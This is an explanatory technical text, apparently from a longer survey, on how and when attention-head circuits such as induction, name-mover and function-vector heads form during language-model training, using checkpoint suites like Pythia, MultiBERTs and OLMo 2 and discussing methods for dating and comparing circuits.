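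Induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improved does not prove that they caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might have learned a more general skill at that time, such as passing information between layers, which made both induction heads and other forms of in-context learning possible. Their large models also had only 15 checkpoints each, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

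They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each available token, the key. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, which normally takes an extra layer. In the modified models, each head could mix the two keys directly:

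new key at position *j* = *s* × *key*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *key*ⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise barely develop in-context learning, did develop it, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence of a causal link than the match in timing, though Olsson and colleagues caution that large models may also use other mechanisms.

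### From a behaviour to a date

Later studies extended this approach to larger circuits. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a behaviour with a clear right answer and score it at every checkpoint, preferably with a measure that changes smoothly.
2. Score the attention heads for each job that the circuit seems to require.
3. Extract the circuit at each checkpoint and test whether it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is overwritten.
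4. Use the same rule to find the onset of the behaviour and of each component, and compare the dates.

The rule matters because most curves have no obvious starting point. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the sharpest upward turn. For a score *f* measured at intervals of Δ, the onset is the step *t* with the highest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

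Suppose an attention head scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.65 at steps 1,000 to 6,000. A rule that dates the onset to the checkpoint where the rate of gain increases most would give step 3,000, because the gain per thousand steps rises from 0.02 just before it to 0.35 just after. A rule that takes the first checkpoint with at least half the final score would give step 4,000. Using one rule for the head and the other for the behaviour could make the head and the behaviour seem to emerge at different times when they changed together.

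### Scoring connections with gradients

To extract a circuit, researchers have to decide which connections between a model's components matter for a behaviour. They usually test this by comparing a normal prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. In indirect-object identification (IOI), for example, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Researchers then run the model on the normal prompt, but send the activation from the corrupted prompt along a single connection. If this makes the model less likely to predict "Mary", that connection matters.

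Testing every connection this way is slow. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 connections in Pythia-410M, so testing each one at all 154 checkpoints would take more than 12 million interventions.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change after a small change to each activation. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*,

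score(*u* → *v*) = (*a*′ᵤ − *a*ᵤ) · *g*ᵥ

where *a*ᵤ and *a*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the normal and corrupted prompts, and *g*ᵥ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. If the output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the score is 0.9, so the method predicts that corrupting this connection would raise the loss by 0.9.

The estimate can fail when a component's effect levels off. Suppose the model's score for the right answer rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the connection appears useless, although corrupting it would lower the score by 1. A version called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging gradients over several points between the two inputs. Here the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change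 of −2 gives the correct effect of −1.

### Dating circuits in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used EAP-IG to extract circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints. At each one they kept the connections with the largest scores and searched for the smallest set that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. They measured behaviour, but not circuits, in the 6.9B and 12B models as well. There were four tasks:

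| Task | Example | Right continuation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The sentence about John and Mary | "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 200 |

All the models except the smallest ended with similar performance on these tasks. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks faster. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models progressed more like the 160M model.

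Tigges and colleagues then dated four types of attention head that support IOI, greater-than or both:

| Head | What it does | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated sequence | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Attends to the right name and copies it | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
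| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of a token that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict | Over a similar period, but at varying speeds |

The models began to solve greater-than problems immediately after their induction heads formed. Name-mover heads appeared during or just before the improvement on IOI. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the new abilities, and suggest that a limit on how fast the heads can form may explain why larger models did not learn faster.

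The agreement between model sizes is only approximate. The range for name-mover heads is fourfold, and only three Pythia checkpoints fall inside it, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The models were also trained on the same text in the same order, so the timing could depend on the data as much as on general properties of transformers. Tigges and colleagues mention a theory that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, which would give similar dates for all models trained on the same text. They also acknowledge that they studied only one family of models with a shared training setup.

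Their scoring method may make heads and behaviour seem to emerge closer together in time than they do. At each checkpoint, they added up the scores of only the heads in the extracted circuit, but they acknowledge that circuits extracted before a model can do the task are generally meaningless. A head that already copied names at step 1,000 might therefore not count until the model could do IOI at step 2,000. Scoring every head at every checkpoint, as Trott did for previous-token heads, would avoid this.

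#### Heads change while the algorithm stays

In the final 160M model, the IOI circuit has three stages. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name, which is the subject (S). The name-mover heads then copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The individual heads in these roles changed during training. Head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout, perhaps because other heads can compensate when one loses its role. Tigges and colleagues do not settle the exact mechanism.

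They used path patching to test whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. This method changes the output of some heads but lets the change affect the answer only through chosen later components. For each of the three stages, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected type. For example, if all the heads that act directly on the answer have a combined effect of 10, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for 7, the share is 70%.

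The shares stayed fairly stable after the circuit first formed in every model from 160M to 2.8B. They were above 70% for the last stage and generally above 50% for the others. The circuits were similar across sizes but not identical. For example, unlike the 160M model, the larger models used heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token.

This is good evidence that the same types of head produced most of the effect throughout training. It does not show that every part of the computation stayed the same, because heads of unknown type could account for nearly half of the effect in the first two stages, and their roles may have changed. Tigges and colleagues analyzed only IOI this way, and they warn that harder tasks may have several solutions, so a model might switch between them.

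#### Circuit overlap and size

Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the circuits changed. This is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit has 20 components, another has 25, and they share 15, the similarity is 15/30, or 0.5. The researchers compared each circuit with those from earlier checkpoints and smoothed the results, giving more weight to recent values.

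Circuits in larger models tended to be more stable than those in the 70M and 160M models. The gendered-pronoun circuits sometimes changed a lot even late in training. In a separate comparison without smoothing, circuits gradually became more similar to the final circuit, but components entered and left throughout.

The difference between model sizes needs to be compared with the similarity expected by chance. Two random circuits that each contain half of a model's components would have a similarity of about 0.33, while two that each contain a tenth would have about 0.05. Part of any difference in stability could therefore come from the circuits occupying different fractions of their models.

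Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold, so only the greater-than result is significant by itself. Tigges and colleagues think that in larger models more heads share the same role, rather than each head having a more specialised one.

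### When matching dates point to the wrong heads

Induction heads are one proposed explanation for in-context learning, and function-vector heads are a competing one. Function-vector heads are attention heads that produce a function vector, which represents the task in the prompt. For example, if a prompt lists ten words with their opposites and then gives an eleventh word, the function vector represents "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples.

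In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with the correct answers. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

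Across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt, began to rise around when induction heads appeared, then continued to improve gradually.

Ablations in fully trained models suggest that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, even though the formation dates point to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced it much more, and the difference grew with model size.

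Leaving the other type of head in place was important because the two scores are correlated. An ordinary ablation of the top induction heads also removes some heads that do both jobs, so an effect of function vectors can be mistaken for an effect of induction.

The result is compatible with the small-model ablations of Olsson and colleagues, who measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. A date for the emergence of in-context learning therefore means little unless the researcher names the measure.

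The ablation does not rule out that induction heads caused the early rise in few-shot accuracy, since a model may depend on one mechanism at step 2,000 and another at the end of training. Repeating the ablation at early checkpoints would help settle this.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt's hypothesis also doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still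 form.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Chen and colleagues did an experiment of this kind with BERT, in which some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head might link adjectives to the nouns they modify, and another might link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by treating the word that each word attended to most strongly as its predicted grammatical partner. They used the best head for each type of relation and calculated the overall accuracy.

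Three ordinary models, trained with different seeds and largely the same setup as the MultiBERTs, all developed the syntactic attention pattern abruptly at around step 20,000, or 2.6 billion tokens. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, began to rise soon afterwards. The loss fell steeply during both changes. The pattern was later more stable in some seeds than in others.

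The order suggests that the attention pattern helps BERT learn grammar. But across seeds, models with more of the pattern were not better at language tasks, so there was reason to doubt that it mattered. To test it directly, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ *A*(*i*, *j*)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the pattern, while a negative λ encourages it. In a fourth set of models, they applied the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps. Each condition had three seeds. These are the average results after 100,000 steps, with standard errors:

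| Training | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 74% ± 2 |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 74% ± 1 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 67% ± 3 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 75% ± 1 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training removed the sudden improvement on BLiMP and left the models with a higher loss. Saved checkpoints cannot provide this kind of evidence, because it requires changing the suspected cause and observing the result. The experiment also differs from ablating a finished model, which may fail only because its other parts had adapted to the component that was removed. A model trained without the pattern can learn another method.

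The models did partly find another method. Random choices would score 50% on BLiMP, so the models' accuracy of 67% preserves about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance. The results support the claim that BERT learns grammar less well without the pattern. Chen and colleagues go further and call the pattern necessary for grammatical abilities, though they acknowledge that the model eventually found other ways to represent some of these abilities.

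The grammar result is also less certain than the effect on loss. The seven-point drop on BLiMP is only about twice its standard error, though the researchers count it as significant in a one-sided test, while the increase in loss is about 18 times its standard error. The penalty may also have disrupted heads that attend to nearby words for other reasons, because grammatically related words are often next to each other. Penalising attention between neighbouring words regardless of their grammatical relation would help to separate this effect from that of suppressing grammatical attention.

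Encouraging the pattern did not improve grammar, and it made the loss much worse. Suppressing it briefly, for 3,000 steps, seemed to help slightly, but Chen and colleagues chose that duration because it gave the best loss of those they tried, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. They think the pattern competes with another way of using context early in training.

The length of the suppression also mattered. After a short suppression, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual once the penalty ended. After a long one, the usual sharp rise never came. The models did worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, during an earlier transition in which suppressed models were learning the other strategy. When a structure forms can therefore matter, because a model that misses the usual time may not develop it later.

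### Different graphs, one computation

Comparing extracted circuits across checkpoints can be unreliable. If the circuits from two checkpoints contain different connections, the model may have changed, or the extraction method may have found a different set that works equally well.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much circuits vary when the model and task stay the same. In their main task, a model reads five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to repeat the target. They made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands and one mixed. For each version, they generated three fresh sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each. With five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

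They used a method called ACDC, which goes through the connections and removes those that have little effect on the output when overwritten. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the connections in pairs of circuits from the same model:

| Model | Words from the same frequency band | Words from different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
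| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Most of the variation already appears in the left-hand column. In the 1.4B model, for example, two extractions for the same task and frequency band shared well under half of their combined connections. The values in the right-hand column are slightly lower for every model, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

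When added to the connections shared by all five frequency bands, the extra connections found for one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. Only 1% to 2% of these extra connections turned up in all three extractions. In the models larger than 70M parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to reach at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also supported the conclusion that the model used the same computation for all of them.

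These tests might have missed real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue and to use a memorised answer when given another. In these models, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave broadly the same result as the copying task.

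The study varied the input words but not the checkpoint or model seed, so it doesn't show how much circuits change during training. But an extraction method that is unstable within one model will also make checkpoints look different. If the circuits extracted from two late checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B had a similarity of 0.38, they might differ no more than two circuits extracted from a single checkpoint. The exact figures won't apply to the results of Tigges and colleagues, who used another extraction method and mostly compared components. Two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently.

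Bayat Makou and colleagues criticise the study by Tigges and colleagues for comparing whole heads without testing whether the changes affected the computation. The path-patching results partly address this criticism for IOI, but there was no equivalent test for the other three tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that in the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy on their copying task, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Tigges and colleagues required each circuit to reach 80% of the model's performance, which partly guards against this problem.

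The choice of prompts adds further variation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary greatly from one input to another. They also cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which different sentence templates for IOI produced systematically different circuits, including in Pythia-160M. An extraction that uses only 70 prompts, as in the IOI experiments of Tigges and colleagues, would be worth repeating with new names and templates.

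#### Testing whether the mechanism changed

A researcher can estimate the noise by extracting several circuits from each checkpoint, using fresh prompts each time. Suppose circuits from the same checkpoint have an average similarity of 0.45. A similarity of 0.43 between circuits from two different checkpoints would then be little evidence of change. If the similarity were 0.20, the graph has probably changed, but the mechanism may still be the same.

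The next test is to use each checkpoint's circuit in the other checkpoint. Components keep the same numbers throughout a run, so the researcher can keep the old circuit's connections in the later model and overwrite all the others. If the old circuit works almost as well as the new one, the two graphs probably describe the same computation. If it fails, the heads may have changed roles, as in the 160M model, and path patching can show whether new heads carry out the same steps.

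The result depends on whether the test keeps only the selected connections or every connection that leaves a selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

Heads with the same number need not have the same function in models trained from different seeds, so a researcher comparing these models first has to match the heads by function, then compare the connections between types of head.

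### Reading a timeline

However well a circuit is measured, its formation can be dated only as precisely as the gap between checkpoints allows. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and only one of Pythia's regularly spaced checkpoints, step 2,000, falls within it. Chen and colleagues saw two stages of grammar learning in their own runs, which they saved more frequently than the MultiBERTs runs, whose checkpoints can barely separate the two stages. A date is therefore best given as an interval, such as "between steps 1,000 and 2,000".

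Graphs with a logarithmic time axis can also make gradual changes look sudden. Suppose a score grows at a constant rate from 0 at the start of training to 1 at 300 billion tokens. On a logarithmic axis from 0.3 to 300 billion tokens, the score is only 0.1 two-thirds of the way across, and the remaining 0.9 appears as a steep rise in the last third. Plotting the same data on a linear axis is a quick way to check for this effect. Chen and colleagues also plotted their results against the size of the model's weights instead of training steps, and the sudden changes remained.

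Shared training settings can make unrelated changes happen at the same point in training, as the learning-rate schedule may do in Pythia. Olsson and colleagues found no such scheduled change during the equivalent window in their own models, so the schedule is less likely to explain the formation of induction heads in general. But it could still affect exactly when they form in Pythia.

The timelines from Tigges and colleagues and from Yin and Steinhardt also come from one run at each Pythia size. Some of the dates probably hold for other seeds, as they did for previous-token heads and the syntactic pattern in BERT, but others may not, as with the number-repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

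A researcher could use the ten ordinary PolyPythias runs at 160M to test directly whether the IOI heads always appear before the model can solve the task, by recording when each type of head appears and when each run first solves it. The same runs would show whether an early name-mover head usually stops performing that role after about 30 billion tokens, as head 4.6 did, or whether that happened only in the original run.

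## Judging what small models show about large ones

Most studies that compare seeds use models with at most 410 million parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is about 170 times the size of a model at that upper limit. A researcher who finds the same kind of attention head in ten small runs still has to judge whether it would form in a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

### Where the seeds run out

No suite in common use has five or more seeds above 410M parameters. The larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, have many checkpoints but few seeds. For the 7B model, the developers ran the last stage of training three times, with 50 billion tokens in a different order each time, and then averaged the three resulting models. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so comparing them can show how much the last stage varies, but not whether a second model trained from scratch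 would develop the same attention heads.

There is one exception at a billion parameters. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes training and releasing twenty 1B models, ten that vary the starting weights and ten that vary the data order. These would let researchers repeat the comparison that the special 160M PolyPythias runs allow, at six times the size. Such a study would need the weights, not just the test results, so whether they are online is worth checking first.

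Cost also limits seed comparisons in newer work. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of cleaning web text for training, measured variation between seeds only at 400M parameters, its smallest size, and describes this as common practice. At that size, the worst of five runs on the new data beat the best of five on the older data, so the result is solid. Applying the same margin of error to larger models assumes that they vary no more between seeds than small ones do. PolyPythias gives some reason to doubt this, since both of its outlier runs were at its largest size.

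*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests training models on an artificial language first. Earlier work at 154M parameters found that this could help in one run and hurt in another, but the paper mostly reports one run per setup at 3B. Three seeds of one 3B setup gave effects of similar direction and size overall, although a measure of verbatim retrieval improved in only two of them. This agreement is encouraging, but the setup also had the largest 3B gain from one of the artificial languages, so its result was less likely to reverse than a smaller one.

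### Similar paths at different sizes

PolyPythias provides some of the best evidence that small models can stand in for larger ones, at least between 14M and 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes at many points in training to find out what linguistic information the models' activations contained. A probe is a small classifier that receives only a model's activations and has to predict a property of each token, such as its part of speech. There were seven tasks, ranging from grammar to sentiment and topic, and three measures:

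- The macro-F1 score measures how accurately the probe labels the tokens, giving each category equal weight.
- The codelength ratio measures how compactly the probe can encode the labels, compared with a probe on the untrained model. Lower is better.
- The subspace angle between probes from consecutive checkpoints measures how far the relevant directions have moved.

For each measure, van der Wal and colleagues joined the values for all tasks and checkpoints into one series per model size, then correlated the series from different sizes. The average correlations were 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. At every size, the probes began to improve at around step 1,000, and most of the gains came before step 10,000. The researchers conclude that results from smaller models are strongly indicative of those from larger ones.

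Small and large models' scores can be highly correlated even when the large model ends up better. Suppose a probe's score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.5 in a small model, and from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9 in a large one. The correlation is exactly 1, although the large model gained twice as much. In PolyPythias, the final codelength ratios, where lower is better, were similar at all sizes on grammatical tasks, but 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the larger models on tasks that depend more on meaning.

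Joining the tasks together can also raise the correlation, because if one task is easier than another at every size, the series will share that difference even if the scores change at different times. The angles also share the influence of the learning-rate schedule, which had the same shape for all the models. They roughly followed it, peaking when the rate did, at around step 2,000. The probing results are therefore better evidence about the general course of training than about the exact timing of any one ability.

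#### Predicting 410M runs from smaller ones

Van der Wal and colleagues also applied training maps across model sizes. They fitted the five states to the weight statistics of models of one smaller size, used those states to label every checkpoint of the ten 410M runs, and repeated their regression on the final scores. R² was 0.96 or 0.97 with states from the 31M, 70M or 160M models, almost as high as with the 410M models' own states, but only 0.18 with states from the 14M models.

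The regression used the final scores of the same ten runs it was supposed to predict, so it was never tested on a new run. With only ten runs, even random numbers would give a fairly high R².

The outliers account for nearly all of the apparent success, as they did with the 410M models' own maps. With the 31M states, the regression's fitted scores were 0.31 to 0.52 standard deviations above the mean for the eight normal runs, 0.56 below it for seed 3 and 2.78 below it for seed 4. A yes-or-no variable marking seed 4 would explain about 90% of the variation in these scores, and adding a second variable for seed 3 would raise this to over 99%.

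States from three of the smaller sizes can therefore be used to identify the two failed 410M runs, but the 14M states did not identify even the worse one. With the 14M states, seed 3 had the lowest fitted score, −1.12, while seed 4, which performed much worse, had a score of −0.21. To test whether any of these maps can rank the normal runs, a researcher would have to leave out both outliers and predict each of the other eight runs from a regression fitted to the remaining seven.

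#### Predicting test scores

Test scores from small models can predict those of much larger ones, but not equally well for every test. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, with an error of around 2% to 3% on several tasks, including the MMLU exam. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which training data would give 1B models better scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, using five orders of magnitude less compute than those models used. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their predictions were better than chance only when they used partly trained 1B models.

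These results concern behaviour. Two models can have similar scores and different circuits, so an accurate prediction of a 13B model's score does not show that the model contains a circuit found in a small one.

### An effect found only in larger models

Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models answer questions better when the terms in them are common in the training text. They could reconstruct the training data, so they counted how often each term had appeared by a given checkpoint. In one task, the models added or multiplied two numbers, and the researchers counted occurrences of the first. In another, the models answered trivia questions, and the researchers counted how often the people, places and things in a question and its answer appeared together.

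In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to correlate positively with term frequency after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. This correlation was largely absent in smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common 10% of numbers and the least common 10% widened as training continued.

A study limited to PolyPythias would probably have missed this link, however many seeds it used, because models below a billion parameters rarely answered correctly, even with up to 16 examples in the prompt. When accuracy is close to zero for all terms, it cannot be much higher for common ones, so failing to find the link would not show that small models handle common and rare terms alike.

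A researcher could look instead at the probability that a small model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 2% for common terms and 0.1% for rare ones, the model will usually be marked wrong on both, even though a term's frequency clearly affects its predictions. Magnusson and colleagues found that measures of this kind, taken from small models using 0.01% of the compute used for the 1B models, predicted which training data would be better in over 80% of comparisons on several tests, including MMLU and two programming tests.

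#### What one run per size can hide

The 2.8B threshold also comes from one run at each size, and a threshold in single runs can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues varied both size and seed in experiments on adding long numbers. No one-layer model, however wide, learned a method that worked on longer numbers. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, and the share of runs that succeeded then rose gradually with depth. The most common result, however, switched abruptly from failure to success, and at a larger size than where successes first appeared.

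A study with one run per size will usually get the most common result at each size. It may therefore miss that some smaller models learn the ability, and so overestimate the size needed to learn it. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

Suppose the frequency effect forms in 30% of runs at 1B and 1.4B, and in 80% of runs at 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. One run at each size would show the effect in only the three largest models about a quarter of the time (0.7² × 0.8³ ≈ 0.25). Biderman and colleagues' result is good evidence that size matters, but not that the effect starts at exactly 2.8B.

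Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained models. Only some of their retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B runs learned the exam's answer format, but all 80 runs of the 1.5B model with the same data mix scored around or above random guessing. However, the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

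### Why some small models get worse

Most Pythia studies examine the final checkpoint, which is not always a small model's best. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that late in training, Pythia models with up to 410M parameters became worse at predicting text from the Pile, a decline they call saturation. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Pythia-160M answered 79.6% correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at the end. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 38.0%.

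The drop in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, because typical accuracy across seeds in PolyPythias also dropped at every size except 410M. It dropped most in the smallest models.

#### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the last step of the model. To score the possible next tokens, a model multiplies its final vector *h*, which has *d* entries, by a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

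scores = *W* *h*

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the hidden-state dimension *d* is only 512 in the 70M model and 768 in the 160M model. A model's scores for those tokens can therefore vary in only *d* independent ways across all input texts.

Suppose *d* is 1 and the weights for three tokens are 1, 0 and −1. The first token is the most likely when *h* is positive and the third when *h* is negative, but no value of *h* makes the second the most likely. If *h* has two entries, the tokens can be arranged in a circle so that each is the most likely for some *h*, but some combinations of probabilities are still impossible. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

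To find out when the limit matters, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices for them with fewer independent directions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, regardless of model size. In the small Pythia models, one direction in the output matrix also abruptly became much stronger than the others at about the time performance fell. The timing doesn't show which change caused the other.

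The bottleneck affects larger models too. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, studied its effect on learning. During training, the error signal for all the tokens passes back through *W*, which compresses it into *d* numbers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, this step removed 95% to 99% of the signal, measured by the length of the vector. It removed less of the signal in wider models.

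They then trained eight models with the same layers and about 2 billion parameters each, varying the number of independent directions in the output matrix from 32 to 4,096. The model with 4,096 directions reached the same loss after 700 million tokens as the model with 32 did after 11 billion. The bottleneck therefore slows learning, but this does not explain why a model would improve and then get worse. In OLMo 2 1B, the share of the signal lost was nearly constant throughout training.

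#### A small model that did not decline

Saturation may depend more on Pythia's design than on model size. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained a 14M model to match Pythia-14M except for one change to the architecture. They placed the feed-forward block in each layer after the attention heads, so that it could use their output, whereas in Pythia the two work in parallel on the same input. The new model did not get worse late in training, and its output matrix did not collapse.

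Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a version on 8 billion tokens with smaller batches. Its output matrix came to use far fewer directions, but its loss did not rise. A low-rank output matrix is therefore not enough to cause saturation. It could still contribute in models with Pythia's design, since the decline in Pythia-14M coincided with a sudden drop in rank.

Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel layers are the cause but leave confirming this to future work. Biderman and colleagues had used parallel layers at every size for consistency, although the usual advice was to avoid them below 6 billion parameters. Training each 14M design with several seeds would show how reliably this choice produces the difference.

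Until it is clear why loss rises late in training in Pythia models with 160M parameters or fewer, anyone who studies one of these models should repeat the main measurement at the checkpoint with the lowest loss. A feature that appears only after that checkpoint may be part of the model's decline, and a larger model that keeps improving may never develop it.

### The same text but a different stage of training

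All the Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens, which is a very different amount of training relative to their size:

| Model | Tokens per parameter at the end of training | Step at which it reaches 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 21,400 | 130 |
| 70M | 4,300 | 670 |
| 160M | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 410M | 730 | 3,900 |
| 2.8B | 107 | 26,700 |
| 12B | 25 | 114,400 |

By a common estimate, training on 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a fixed compute budget. The 14M model passes that point almost immediately, while the 12B model reaches it 80% of the way through training. Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing model sizes without the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, which makes the difference in tokens per parameter even larger. Counted this way, the 70M model trains on about 15,900 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on 26.

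Some events depend on the total amount of training and not on the number of training tokens per parameter. Previous-token heads begin to form at around step 1,000 in Pythia models from 14M to 410M, when the smallest has been trained on 150 tokens per parameter and the largest on only five. The frequency effect in trivia and arithmetic doesn't follow this ratio either. At step 65,000, the effect began in the larger models but not in the 70M model, even though the 70M model had been trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on only 11.

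Pythia alone isn't enough to separate the possible causes of saturation, because its smaller models are narrower and also train for longer relative to their size. The matched 14M model from Kulkarni and colleagues helps because it trained under the same conditions and did not decline.

Comparing Pythia checkpoints with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters does not isolate the effect of size. At step 5,000, the 410M model has been trained on 26 tokens per parameter, about the same as the finished 12B model. But its learning rate is still close to its peak, while the 12B model's has fallen almost to its final value. A difference between these two checkpoints could come from size, the learning rate or the total amount of text. DataDecide avoids part of this problem by training every size at the same ratio and with its own full learning-rate schedule. An effect that changes with size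 in the same way in both suites is less likely to be a product of either design.

### How the suites differ from newer models

The suites also use older training text. The Pile dates from 2020 and is in English, and the Stanford GPT-2 models and the MultiBERTs use even older collections. A feature for some kind of text may be missing from all ten PolyPythias seeds because the Pile contained little text of that kind.

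Training methods have changed too. OLMo 2 models go through a main stage of training, then a shorter one on higher-quality text. The developers then train versions to follow instructions, using example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The seed suites include none of these later stages, so researchers can't use them to test whether circuits for following instructions recur across seeds, or whether a circuit from the first stage survives the later ones. A researcher could test the second question in OLMo 2 by applying the same ablations to the base model and the instruction-following version, but only for one run at each size.

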